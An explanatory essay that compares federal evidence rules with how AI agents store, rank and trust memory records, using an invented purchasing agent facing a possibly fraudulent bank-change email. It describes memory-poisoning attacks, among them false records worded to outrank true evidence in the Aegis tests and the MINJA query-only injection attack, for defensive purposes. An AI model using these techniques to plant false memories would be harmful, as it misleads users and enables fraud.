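# What Courts' Rules for Admitting Records Suggest About When AI Agents Should Trust Their Memory

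## How agents use memory and how courts test records

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a search engine, an email account or a payment system, to carry out tasks with many steps. The model usually doesn't change between tasks, so anything the agent should remember has to be kept in an outside store, which developers call its memory. Each item in that store is a memory record, which may hold a fact, an event, a summary of a conversation, or a lesson about how to do a job. The agent may act on a record months later, when it can no longer observe the event behind it.

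Courts have a similar problem, because a judge or jury works out what happened largely from letters, emails and database entries that other people made. The law of evidence governs which of these records a court may use. Lawyers distinguish a record's admissibility, which is whether the court may consider it at all, from its weight, which is how much it counts once admitted.

### From an event to an action

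Some models now accept inputs of one or two million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so a developer could in principle give an agent its whole history at every turn. Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko (2026), in *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, explain why this works badly. Models lose information in the middle of long inputs, and rereading everything each time takes time and money. Facts also go out of date. If a user moves from Berlin to Lisbon, something has to replace the old address or mark it as old.

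*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes memory as a cycle of formation, evolution and retrieval. In full, an agent writes a record of an event, consolidates it, retrieves it, places it in the model's input and then acts.

Writing turns an event, such as a user's remark, a tool result or an incoming email, into a record. Some systems keep the raw text, while others have a language model extract short statements from it. Mem0, a popular memory framework, reduces conversations to standalone facts, such as "the user is vegetarian." In GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, the agent decides when to write a record and calls a storage tool to do it. In an example from GitHub (2026), an agent reviewing a code change finds the same version number in three files. It stores the fact that the three must match, why this matters, and the file and line where each number appears.

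Consolidation means rewriting conversations or older records into shorter stored statements. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled process called "dreaming", which goes through past sessions and existing records, extracts patterns that no single agent could see, and restructures the memory. Developers can review the changes first or let the process apply them automatically. But each layer of compression, summary or fact extraction discards information, according to *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 memory systems on workloads drawn from 11 datasets.

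When a new task arrives, the system selects some of the stored records (retrieval) and places them in the model's input. Hu and colleagues write the agent's choice of action as

a = π(o, m, Q)

where o is what the agent observes now, m is the retrieved memory, Q is the task, and π is the policy that turns these into an action. The formula keeps o and m apart. In a typical system, though, both reach the model as text in the same input, and a line from an old email can look much like a result that a tool returned a second ago unless the system labels them.

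The final step is the action, and an agent that retrieves the right record may still use it badly. Sheverev and colleagues note that systems with near-perfect recall on conversational tests can drop to 40–60% when the agent must use the same facts inside a larger task, such as navigating a website. The reverse problem, where the agent acts on a bad record, matters more for a comparison with courts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, distinguish what influenced an action from what supported it, and point out that a false memory can cause an action without supporting it.

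Despite these problems, memory helps agents in practice. In a comparison by GitHub, developers merged 90% of its coding agent's proposed changes when the agent had memory and 83% when it didn't.

### Facts and experiences

Hu and colleagues distinguish factual memory, which holds knowledge from the agent's dealings with users and its surroundings, from experiential memory, which the agent builds up by doing tasks. They also describe working memory, which matters less here because it lasts only for a single task. A stored fact might be a customer's address. A stored experience records how the agent did an earlier job, to guide it in a new one, and may be a full log of the steps, a short lesson or a reusable procedure. According to *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026), experiences support planning and better strategies, while factual memory has to preserve fine details about a particular user.

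Language-model agents have had experience memory since at least 2023. In the Reflexion system, the agent wrote a critique of its attempt at a task and received it as part of its input for the next attempt. Its designers kept only one to three critiques at a time because a larger collection gave the agent contradictory advice. ExpeL, another early system, drew general lessons from many tasks. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) explains that a language model voted ExpeL's lessons up or down, and the system deleted any lesson whose count fell to zero.

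A stored fact, such as an address, is either correct or incorrect, but a lesson can accurately describe what worked last time and still be bad advice today because circumstances have changed. This matters in practice because agents tend strongly to follow past runs that succeeded. The survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) warns that even corrected logs can lead to errors when the context changes slightly, if the agent stores them without drawing out the general point.

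### How a system chooses what to retrieve

The classic method comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), which describes a simulated village whose inhabitants were language-model agents. Each agent kept a long list of observations, far too many to fit in the model's input, so the system scored every record and included the top-ranked ones that fitted:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

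Recency starts at 1, and the system multiplies it by 0.995 for every hour of village time since it last retrieved the record. After a day without use it is about 0.89, and after a week about 0.43. The language model rates importance from 1 to 10 when the system creates the record. Tidying a room got a 2, and asking someone on a date got an 8. Relevance measures how close the record is in meaning to the current situation. The system converts both texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and computes the cosine of the angle between them. It then rescales each of the three values to between 0 and 1. The researchers set all three weights (the α's) to 1, so the total lies between 0 and 3.

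Recency counts from the last time the agent retrieved a record, not from the event the record describes. A false record therefore stays recent as long as the agent keeps retrieving it.

The formula also has no term for origin, meaning the person, tool, document or agent the content first came from. A record in the village held a description, the time of its creation and the time of its last use. Two records with the same wording and times get the same score, whoever supplied the content. When an agent drew a general conclusion from its observations, the system stored pointers to the records behind it, but the formula did not use them.

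Sheverev and colleagues write that most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme, though designs now vary a good deal. The system in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* scores importance and relevance but not recency. Published descriptions of Mem0 differ slightly. Sheverev and colleagues list relevance, importance and recency, while Zhou and colleagues and *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) describe a search by similarity. A-Mem finds a similar record and then follows links to its neighbours. Zep combines similarity, keyword search and a search through a graph of connected facts. In other designs, the model runs the search itself. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, for example, records are files that the agent opens with its ordinary tools, and an audit log shows developers which agent and session a record came from. None of these ranking methods,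 as described, scores a record by its origin.

There are exceptions. *MAP-Graph* (2026) presents a research system that removes records the agent has no permission to read, then scales the scores of the rest by a measure of trust that accounts for the sources and earlier records behind each one. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) examines a released system that adds trust to the weighted sum, where a high enough similarity can still outweigh it. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes an agent that can filter its records by source or speaker and open the original material. Copilot instead puts a project's most recent records in the prompt, with an instruction to check the cited lines of code for support before relying on any record. GitHub also deletes records that go unused for 28 days.

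### What a federal court asks of a record

The main rules for US federal courts are in the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) prints them as amended to December 1, 2024. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2026) contains an order that changes part of the hearsay rule, effective December 1, 2026.

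A dispute over a yacht produced a well-known guide to how these rules apply to electronic records. Lightning struck the boat in 2004, and its owners claimed $36,000 for damage to the hull. An arbitrator awarded $14,100. The court then had to decide whether the arbitration agreement allowed a partial award. The agreement was ambiguous, and emails between the lawyers might have shown what the two sides meant. Both sides attached the emails to their motions, but neither offered a sworn statement or anything else to show that they were genuine. Grimm (2007), in *Lorraine v. Markel American Insurance*, rejected both motions, leaving the parties free to try again with proper support. Grimm, a federal magistrate judge in Maryland, then set out the rules as "a series of hurdles" for the proponent, the party offering the record. If hearsay and its exceptions count separately, there are six questions:

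1. Is the record relevant? Under Rule 401 it must have some tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable.
2. Is it genuine? Rule 901(a) requires enough evidence for a finding that the record is what the proponent claims it is. Lawyers call this authentication, and as the Nora Foundation's *An Engineer’s Tour of the Federal Rules of Evidence* explains, it is a separate matter from whether the contents are true.
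3. Is it hearsay? Rule 801 defines hearsay as a statement that a person made outside the current proceeding and that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Hearsay is inadmissible unless an exception covers it.
4. Does an exception apply? Rules 803, 804 and 807 contain the exceptions, including one for records that a business makes as part of its regular activity.
5. Is it the original? A party that wants to prove the content of a document generally needs the original or an acceptable duplicate (Rules 1001–1008). For electronic data, an accurate printout counts as an original.
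6. Would it mislead more than it helps? Under Rule 403 the judge may exclude even relevant evidence if its value as proof is substantially outweighed by dangers such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury.

A record that fails at any hurdle stays out.

Both the retrieval score and the court's list include "relevance", but in retrieval the word usually means similarity of wording or topic, while in court it means a bearing on a fact in dispute. A supplier's holiday greeting might score well in a search for the supplier's name, yet have no bearing on whether the supplier was paid.

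Under Rule 104, the judge decides whether a statement is hearsay and whether an exception applies. In doing so, the judge may consider material that the jury may not see, except privileged material such as a client's confidential talks with a lawyer. For authentication, the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the record genuine. If so, the jury sees the record and decides whether it is genuine. The jury also decides how much weight to give an admitted record. When there is no jury, the judge is also the fact-finder.

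The proponent, the party offering the record, must lay the foundation by supplying the facts that make the record admissible. For an email, this could be testimony from someone who sent or received it. The opponent, the party resisting the record, can challenge that foundation. How strong the proof must be depends on the question.

### Four records in a purchasing agent's memory

Consider an invented agent that buys parts for a small manufacturer. It can request quotations, place orders and pay invoices. Company policy calls for two quotations on each order. A factory manager now asks for valves urgently, and an invoice from a regular supplier, Delmar Fittings, is waiting for payment. The agent's memory contains these four records:

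| Record | Stored text | How it entered memory | Decision it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Invoice 2207 from Delmar Fittings, $18,400, paid March 3 | The accounting tool returned this entry when the agent queried it | Whether to pay the invoice |
| B | Delmar Fittings has a new bank account ending in 0926 | The agent wrote this note after reading an email | Where to send the money |
| C | Delmar Fittings is approved for rush orders | Another agent wrote this in a summary and put it in shared memory | Whether to order the valves from Delmar |
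| D | Skipping the second quotation was fine | The agent wrote this lesson after an earlier order | Whether to ask a second supplier for a price |

Records A, B and C are stored facts that name the supplier, Delmar, so a similarity search for Delmar would probably find them. Record D is a stored experience that doesn't name the supplier, but a search for how to handle a routine order could bring it up.

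These four entries reached memory by different routes. The payment entry came directly from the company's accounting software. The bank note depends on whoever sent the email, who might be Delmar's accounts department or a thief. The approval rests on evidence that the purchasing agent has never seen, and it was worded by another agent that may have left out a condition or an expiry date. The lesson about quotations is the agent's judgment of its own work. "Fine" might mean that the agent later compared prices and found the first one fair, or only that the parts arrived and nobody complained.

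## Excluding a record or giving it less weight

Whether to admit a record and how much weight to give it are separate decisions. A defendant's letter to a lawyer may be accurate and convincing, but a judge will usually exclude it because the law protects such letters. Jurors may still give no weight to a letter that the judge admits if they think its writer was lying.

Courts sometimes confuse whether to admit evidence with how much weight to give it. Under Rule 702, a party that calls an expert witness must first satisfy the judge that the expert's method is reliable. Furman (2026), a federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts treated this requirement as a question of weight. Rulemakers amended Rule 702 in 2023 to spell out what the party calling the expert must prove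 to the judge.

### What the judge has to find

Whether a record is admissible often depends on a preliminary fact, such as whether a company made the record as part of its regular activity. Under Rule 104(a), the judge decides most of these facts, and the party offering the record must prove them by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that they are more likely true than not. This standard comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987), not from the rule's text.

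Rule 104(b) sets a lower standard for evidence that is relevant only if some other fact is true. Berman (2026), in *My Old Friend, “Conditional Relevance,” May Not Be Dead*, quotes two examples from the official notes of 1972. A spoken warning can show that a person had notice of something only if that person heard it. A letter can count as someone's admission only if that person wrote or authorized it. The judge only has to decide that a jury could reasonably find that the person heard the warning, or wrote or authorized the letter, and need not personally believe it.

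The Supreme Court applied this lower standard in *Huddleston v. United States* (1988). Guy Huddleston was on trial over a load of stolen videocassettes and denied knowing that they were stolen. To show that he did know, prosecutors offered evidence that he had also sold new televisions for $28 each. This evidence mattered only if the televisions were stolen too, and prosecutors had no direct proof that they were. The Court held unanimously that the trial judge did not have to find that the televisions were stolen, because a jury could reasonably conclude that they were from the low price, the large number of sets and the lack of a bill of sale.

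Suppose the trial judge had put the chance that the televisions were stolen at 40%. The judge would have had to exclude the evidence under Rule 104(a) but could have admitted it under Rule 104(b), because a reasonable juror might look at the same facts and put the chance above 50%.

Courts use two standards largely because of what jurors would do if the preliminary fact turned out to be false. If jurors decide that a letter is a forgery, they will probably ignore it. But they may still believe a letter after learning that it was a private message to a lawyer, so the judge has to settle that question before they see it. Similarly, according to a draft note in Furman's report, the lower standard suits facts that a jury can judge as well as the court can, with little risk of confusion or unfair prejudice.

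### The changes proposed in 2026

In May 2026 Furman's committee voted unanimously to seek public comment on changes to Rules 104(a) and 104(b). The amended Rule 104(a) would state that the preponderance standard applies to every preliminary fact unless another rule provides otherwise. The amendment to Rule 104(b) would abolish the special category of evidence whose relevance depends on a fact. For any question of relevance, the proponent would have to show that "the trier of fact could reasonably find" that the evidence meets Rule 401. The judge could rely on the evidence itself, other evidence, and common knowledge and experience. The judge could still admit evidence on the condition that further proof comes later.

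Supporters of the change to Rule 104(b) argue that practically all evidence depends on some further fact for its relevance. Ronald Allen, a law professor who spoke to the committee, gave the example of a prison fight. The prisoner claimed self-defence and wanted to show that the guards were putting on leather gloves as they came to his cell. The prison was the town's main employer, so local jurors would know that guards who put on gloves intended to fight. In Chicago, a witness would have to explain this to the jury, but the gloves would be evidence of the same thing.

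One committee member had seen no problems with the current rule in practice and thought the proposal was "a fix in search of a problem." But the committee agreed that the two amendments had to go together. If rulemakers changed only Rule 104(a), judges could read it as requiring a preponderance of the evidence for ordinary questions of relevance, a stricter standard than most courts apply now. According to the Judicial Conference's *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026), the public can comment until February 15, 2027, and the changes could take effect on December 1, 2028 at the earliest.

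A similarity search of an agent's memory might miss a note about Allen's gloves, because the note shares few words or ideas with the question of who started the fight.

### Relevant records that a judge can exclude or restrict

Rule 403 lets a judge exclude a relevant record only if dangers such as unfair prejudice or needless repetition substantially outweigh its value as proof. If the two are about equal, the judge admits the record.

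*Old Chief v. United States* (1997) shows how the balance works. Prosecutors charged Johnny Old Chief with having a gun despite an earlier felony conviction. He offered to concede the conviction, but the prosecutors wanted to tell the jury that it was for a serious assault. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the trial judge should have kept the details out. The concession proved the same point without tempting jurors to convict Old Chief for his past.

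Accurate records can also mislead an agent. In one experiment in *Utility Under Attack*, a model had to answer questions by combining facts from several conversations. Its accuracy fell from 0.742 with 15 retrieved records to 0.677 with 30 and 0.613 with 50. The extra records looked plausible, and the model counted things it should have left out. This is a reason to give memory systems a version of Rule 403, under which they leave out records that add little and may confuse the model.

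Rule 105 covers evidence that is admissible for one purpose but not for another, or against one party but not another. If a party asks in time, the judge must restrict the evidence to its proper use and instruct the jury accordingly. Record B in the purchasing agent's memory, the note that Delmar Fittings has a new bank account, could be treated the same way. The note is fair evidence that somebody asked for payments to go to a different account, but poor evidence that the account belongs to Delmar. Under a rule like Rule 105, the agent could use the note as a reason to telephone Delmar, but not to direct a payment. Unless the payment software enforces that limit, the agent must be able to ignore part of what it has read, as courts assume jurors can.

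### A filter before ranking and a term in the score

A developer can build rules like these into retrieval at two points. A filter removes records before the system ranks them, so the system can't retrieve a barred record however well it matches the question. A term in the ranking formula raises or lowers a record's score based on a quality such as the trustworthiness of its source, but a strong result on one quality can offset a weak result on another.

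A filter works much like a ruling on admissibility. A score, which resembles a measure of weight, usually decides admission too, because only the top-ranked records go into the model's input. If there are 15 places, the sixteenth-ranked record has no influence on the answer. A juror can give a doubtful letter a little weight, but a ranking system can only include it or leave it out, and any finer weighing is up to the model.

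### False records against a trust score

*Utility Under Attack*, by Arulnidhi Karunanidhi, tests what happens when false records compete with true ones in Aegis, an open-source memory system made by Karunanidhi's own company. The questions came from LongMemEval, a standard benchmark that requires a system to find answers in long chat histories. With no false records in its memory, Aegis scored 0.850 on a sample of 120 questions.

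For each question, a language model then wrote three short exchanges that stated a wrong answer in the question's own wording. For instance, one user had 20 Spotify playlists, and the false records gave the number as 15. The 360 false records made up about 1.2% of the corpus (the whole set of stored records) and contained no instructions to the agent or hidden tricks. Accuracy fell to 0.300. The system retrieved 15 records per question, and 20% of them were false, so it retrieved all three false records every time. One of the three always ranked first.

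Aegis screens each new record before storing it. In a separate test, the full screening process caught 83% of malicious instructions hidden in content such as tool results, and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious words. But Aegis refused none of the 360 false records. A wrong number of playlists looks just like a right one, so the screen would need another source for the correct number to catch the error.

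That left the ranking score as the only defence. If all else is equal between two records, the score comes down to

score = wₛ · similarity + wₜ · trust

Trust depends only on the channel through which a record arrived. It is 0 for an untrusted channel, such as a web page or a tool's output, and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. Aegis shipped with wₛ = 0.60 and wₜ = 0.15, which gives a record from a conversation a head start of 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105. An untrusted record can overcome this if its similarity to the question is higher by more than

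0.105 / 0.60 = 0.175

The false records copied the question's wording, and their similarity was 0.32 higher than that of the true evidence. This added 0.60 × 0.32 = 0.192 to their scores, far more than the head start of 0.105. As expected from these numbers, the trust term barely changed accuracy, which was 0.317 with it and 0.300 without it. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.80).

Karunanidhi then raised wₜ to 0.35 and lowered wₛ to 0.45. The head start became 0.245, so an untrusted record now needed a similarity advantage of 0.245 / 0.45 = 0.544. The false records' advantage was only 0.32, so they no longer beat the true evidence, and accuracy rose to 0.475.

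In this first test every untrusted record was false, so the trust label gave away which records to ignore. Two further corpora removed this advantage:

| What the untrusted records were | Accuracy without the trust term | Accuracy with wₜ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the false records | 0.300 | 0.475 |
| The false records and many harmless ones that held no answers | 0.3167 | 0.7000 |
| The true evidence, with no false records in memory | 0.8583 | 0.0417 |

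In the corpus with many harmless untrusted records, about 94% of the records the system treated as untrusted were harmless, and the larger weight still helped. But none of those harmless records contained an answer, so ranking them lower also removed distractions. Karunanidhi therefore treats 0.7000 as an upper limit on the benefit.

When the true evidence came through untrusted channels, the larger weight kept all of it from reaching the model, and the system answered only five of the 120 questions correctly. In 96% of its answers the model said that it didn't know, which is safer than making something up. Karunanidhi constructed this corpus as a worst case. If a tenth of the evidence in a real system came through untrusted channels, the same reasoning suggests that the system would fail on about a tenth of the questions it could otherwise answer.

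The larger weight suppressed honest records more than false ones. In the first test, false records still took 8.8% of the places, or about 1.3 of every 15, probably because they closely matched the questions. In the other two corpora, honest untrusted records took no places. A setting like this could keep the purchasing agent from seeing a real change of bank account that arrived by email.

Karunanidhi concludes that no weight works for a score of this form, at least with similarities like those in the tests. A weight large enough to keep out false records worded to resemble the question also keeps out legitimate untrusted ones. The conclusion rests on one memory system and one method of measuring similarity. The arithmetic applies to any score that adds trust to similarity, but not to one that multiplies them, as MAP-Graph's does. The attack was also weak, because the language model wrote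 each false record in a single pass and didn't revise it to rank higher.

As an alternative, Karunanidhi proposes limiting how many of the retrieved places untrusted records may occupy. False records could not exceed that limit, however well they matched the question, and some places would still be open to honest untrusted records. Karunanidhi has not built or tested this. The attack in the experiment used three false records per question, so a limit of three places in 15 would have let in all of them. With a limit of one or two, an honest untrusted record would have to compete with false records that match the question better. The limit would also fail if an attacker could get a false record labelled as trusted.

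### A filter that depends on the question

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context*, studied filters more directly. They borrow the lawyers' term and call a record admissible if the agent may use it for the request at hand. This depends on three conditions. The record must belong to the right person or project (n), the governing policy must permit its use (g), and its state, such as current or superseded, must suit the question (ℓ). Each condition has the value 1 if the record meets it, 0 if it doesn't, and ? if the available information leaves the matter unresolved. The rule is

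a = n ∧ g ∧ ℓ

where a, the admissibility of the record, is 0 if any condition is 0, 1 if all three are 1, and ? otherwise. A record that belongs to the wrong person is therefore inadmissible even if nothing else about it is known. Relevance is a separate value, r, and a record is usable only if it is both relevant and admissible (u = r ∧ a).

Whether a record meets the condition on its state depends on the question. In one of the test conversations, a user gave March 7 as the departure date for a trip to Lisbon and later wrote that the original flight on March 14 was going ahead. If the user asks which date belongs in an out-of-office reply, March 7 is inadmissible because it has been superseded. In another conversation, a user asked how the timing of a diabetes drug had changed, so the agent needed all the superseded times to answer.

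The same applies to Delmar's bank details. Suppose the purchasing agent's memory also held Delmar's old account number. If the change were real, that record would be inadmissible on the question of where to send the money. But it would be essential for checking whether the supplier had changed its account recently, as a careful clerk would do before paying. A system that deletes old values to keep its memory tidy would delete the record that could warn the agent of the change.

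A working system has to do something with an unresolved record, and courts have rules for this. Under Rule 104(a), if the judge can't tell whether a preliminary fact is true, the proponent has failed to prove it and the record stays out, so in effect ? becomes 0. Under Rule 104(b), a judge who is just as unsure can still admit the record if a jury could reasonably find that the fact is true. Wang and colleagues tested filters of both kinds. Their ownership filter dropped any record that had no owner label, while their policy and state filters removed only known violations. Record C, the note that Delmar is approved for rush orders, has no expiry date, so its state is unresolved. A strict filter would hide the approval from the agent, which might then have to ask for a new one, while an agent with a lenient filter might rely on an approval that ended last year.

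Wang and colleagues ran their main test on 3,767 questions from two public benchmarks. Each record had a trusted label, which they call a namespace, identifying the account or person it belonged to. The system's top 20 results contained 43.2% of the required evidence when it searched everyone's records and 53.3% when it searched only the right namespace. The share of questions for which it found at least 80% of the required evidence rose from 23.7% to 31.1%. The filtered search also needed 98.3% fewer similarity comparisons.

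The design of the test made some improvement likely but left its size open, because all the required evidence was in the right namespace and removing everything else could only move it up the ranking. A smaller pool of records does not explain the gain, because a random selection of the same size found only 6.1% of the evidence. The advantage did depend on correct labels, surviving when 10% of the namespace labels were missing but not when 20% were.

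Filtering records by their state was less successful. In a test with the top 100 results, removing superseded records for every question lowered the share of required evidence retrieved from 86.6% to 82.4%. Falsely labelling 2% of current records as stale was enough to make results worse than with no such filter, while falsely labelling up to 50% of stale records as current caused no comparable failure.

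If a system has no labels, a developer might ask a language model to judge admissibility from the text alone. Wang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash on 72 cases. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 23% of the inadmissible records and wrongly rejected 5.9% of the required evidence, while Gemini caught 5% and wrongly rejected 2.0%. When the researchers looked for a setting that would reject no more than 1% of the required evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol could meet that limit only by admitting every record, and Gemini could not meet it at any setting. A rule based on the benchmarks' own labels lost none of the required evidence. A stronger model would probably do better, but it would still have trouble when the text doesn't show who owns the record or what came later.

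It is less clear how much harm an inadmissible record does once the model sees it. Three models answered more accurately with the filtered search, by 5.3 to 6.8 percentage points. But that search also found more of the required evidence, so the gain may have little to do with excluding inadmissible records. To isolate the effect of seeing a record, the researchers wrote 16 scenarios, put a unique marker phrase in each record, and compared the model's answers with and without the record in its input.

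A relevant but inadmissible record did not make GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.6 Flash more likely to print the record's marker. The rate of printing it rose by 15.6 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 12.5 points for Claude Opus 5, but only DeepSeek's increase was statistically distinguishable from zero. All four models repeated admissible records much more often, so they could evidently distinguish the two kinds in these scenarios. The test counted only printed markers, so it would miss a record that changed an answer without appearing in it.

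These models did much better with inadmissible records than the model in Karunanidhi's test did with false ones. One likely reason is that a false playlist count comes with no sign that anything is wrong.

### Choosing between a filter and a score

A filter suits a question that the system can answer from a reliable label, without judging what the record claims. The clearest case is whether a record belongs to the right person. Another customer's delivery address looks as convincing as the right one, much like the private letter that a judge keeps from the jury, so it makes little sense to leave the choice to the model. People also agree about ownership. When Wang and colleagues had two annotators label 207 pairs of records and questions, their agreement on ownership was 0.98, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

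They scored 0.67 on whether a record was current, but only 0.08 on whether its use was prohibited. A filter for superseded records can therefore work if it has good labels and accounts for whether the question is about the present or the past. A filter for prohibited records needs rules specific enough for two people to apply them the same way. Wang and colleagues recommend filtering by authenticated ownership first, adding other filters only where their labels are reliable, and flagging unresolved cases instead of assuming permission.

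A source's reliability is a matter of degree, so it fits naturally as a term in the score used to rank records. But the developer has to work out beforehand how much more similar to the query an unreliable record must be to outrank a reliable one, and whether the term could exclude the only evidence available. Limiting how many of the retrieved records can come from unreliable sources might avoid total exclusion, if it holds up in tests. Showing the model each record's source would also help, because the model could then do some of the weighing that a jury does.

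Neither a filter nor a score can establish that a record is true. When the agent prepares to pay Delmar's invoice, a filter can remove other companies' records and a score can rank the accounting entry above the note from the email, but the agent still won't know whether the account ending in 0926 belongs to Delmar. Rule 104(b) lets a court admit evidence on the condition that supporting proof is introduced later. The agent could similarly consider the note on the condition that someone confirms the number with Delmar before any payment is made.

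## Showing where a record came from

Record B, the note about Delmar's new bank account, may be based on a real notice from Delmar or on a thief's email. Courts treat this as a question of authentication. Under Rule 901(a), the party offering an item must say what it is and produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to agree. Rule 104(b) sets the same low standard.

Because the test depends on the proponent's description, the same item can pass under one description and fail under another. For example, it is easy to show that a printout is a copy of a web page that existed on a certain day, but much harder to show that a particular person wrote the page.

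### How parties authenticate a record

Rule 901(b) lists examples of sufficient proof. The simplest is testimony from a witness with knowledge, such as a person who signed a contract and can confirm that the paper in court is that contract.

A party without such a witness can rely on distinctive characteristics, meaning the item's appearance and contents, considered along with the circumstances. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes a recent Iowa case, *State v. Amyda*. A woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. The police never recovered the device that recorded it, and nobody could testify to how it was made. But the woman recognized her bedroom, her clothes, her body and a tattoo on the defendant's hand. The Iowa Supreme Court held that her testimony was enough.

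Rule 902(14), in force since December 2017, covers copies of electronic data, which in practice are checked by comparing hash values. A hash value is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing a single letter of the file almost certainly changes the string, so if the original and the copy have the same hash value, they are almost certainly identical. A qualified person can certify the match in writing, so the party offering the copy doesn't have to call a witness, but it must give the other side notice and a chance to object. According to the committee's note to the rule, a defendant can accept that the copy of a hard drive is exact and still deny having put the files there.

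### A profile page with no proven author

*United States v. Vayner* (2014) shows how evidence that looks convincing can fail. Prosecutors accused Aliaksandr Zhyltsou of supplying a forged birth certificate. Their main witness, Vladyslav Timku, testified that the certificate came from a Gmail account named "azmadeuz". To connect Zhyltsou with the account, prosecutors offered a printed profile page from VK, a Russian social network. The page showed Zhyltsou's photograph, his name in a slightly different spelling, places where Timku said Zhyltsou had worked, and the Skype name "Azmadeuz". The government agent who introduced the page had simply found it online.

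The trial judge admitted the printout and the jury convicted Zhyltsou, but a federal appeals court threw out the conviction. The prosecutors had described the page as Zhyltsou's profile, but they had no evidence that he had created or controlled it. Timku knew everything on the page, and other people probably did too. The court compared the page to a flyer found on the street with Zhyltsou's Skype address on it. A judge would not accept such a flyer as his work without some evidence that it came from him.

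No one showed that the details in *Vayner* were inaccurate, but many people could have typed them. A detail is good evidence of who produced a record only if other people would have had trouble supplying it.

### Genuine, unaltered and true

Whether a letter is genuine is a separate question from whether its contents are true. A matching hash doesn't establish either, because it shows only that a copy is exact. For record B, both the note and the email behind it need to be checked for genuineness, because the agent wrote only the note.

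| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Genuine as the agent's note | A signature that the memory software added when it stored the note |
| Unaltered | A hash value that still matches the one from the day of storage |
| Genuine as a notice from Delmar | Confirmation from someone at Delmar |
| True: the account belongs to Delmar | Confirmation from Delmar or its bank of the full account number |

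A developer can easily automate the checks in the first two rows, but those checks would also pass if the email came from a thief.

### Labels that the model cannot write

For an agent, the natural equivalent of authentication is a label that records where each memory record came from, added when the system stores the record. The software around the model is better suited to writing this label than the model itself, because it fetches the inputs, such as emails, and so has their sources. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model can't reliably tell which source a piece of its input came from.

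That software could attach a label listing everything in the model's input at the time, then sign the record and label together. A digital signature is a value computed with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text. The model must not have access to the secret key, or an attacker could get the model to sign something false.

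The label also needs a rule that no writer may raise its own level of trust. One way to express this is

t(record) = min(t(writer), t(x₁), …, t(xₙ))

where t is the level of trust and x₁ to xₙ are the items in the model's input when it wrote the record. Kenneth Biba described policies of this kind for secure computer systems in the 1970s. Suppose the purchasing agent's own notes normally have a trust level of 0.7 and outside emails have a level of 0, as in the Aegis memory system's scale for channels. Record B then gets 0, even though a trusted agent wrote it.

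The rule's drawback is that once the agent has read one outside email, everything it writes in that session drops to 0, including an accurate note of what the factory manager ordered that morning. Developers could have the agent read outside material in a separate session. They could instead ask the model which input each statement came from, but that would bring back the weakness the label was meant to avoid.

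The system also needs a way to raise trust in a record, or no supplier could ever change banks. The record's writer can't do this, but a clerk in the accounts department can, by calling Delmar and adding a confirmation under the clerk's own name. In legal terms, the clerk is finding a witness with knowledge. The clerk has to call a number the company had before the email arrived, because a thief could have put a false one in the email.

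A court might well let a jury consider the email behind record B as a message from Delmar. If it came from Delmar's usual address, answered an earlier message and mentioned invoice 2207, a judge could find that it had enough distinctive characteristics to authenticate it. But a thief who had broken into Delmar's mailbox could send an email with the same characteristics. Courts can accept that risk under Rule 901(a) because the other side can argue forgery and the jury can reject the email. A payment agent usually has neither safeguard, so passing the equivalent of Rule 901(a) is not a good enough reason to send money. The label's main benefit is to keep the agent from later treating an unverified email as something it established itself.

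### Records the agent wrote at a stranger's prompting

Origin labels are harder to rely on when the agent itself wrote a false record and nobody tampered with it. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that an ordinary user can cause this. Their attack, MINJA, works on agents that save past requests, and their own reasoning about them, to guide later tasks. The attacker can't edit the memory or see other people's requests, and only sends requests that lead the agent to reason wrongly. The agent stores its faulty reasoning and may repeat it when another user asks something similar. In a medical system, for example, a question about one patient could return another patient's prescription.

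The researchers tested three agents running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o: one for online shopping, one for hospital records and one for general questions. On average, 98.2% of attempts to get a malicious record into memory succeeded, and the agents followed the malicious reasoning in 76.8% of later tests.

One of these records would have a valid signature and a matching hash. If its label named only the agent as the source, it would look as reliable as any other record. A label that followed the trust rule would show that the content depended on a stranger's request, and the system could then keep the record from other users. But MINJA assumes that all users share one memory, which is common because agents learn more from many people's tasks. Blocking every record that depends on another user's request would also block the records from honest users' tasks.

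MINJA also exploits users' role in approving records. In the design Dong and colleagues describe, feedback from the user who made the request helps determine whether the agent keeps the record. An attacker can therefore vouch for their own record, which a rule against raising one's own trust level should forbid.

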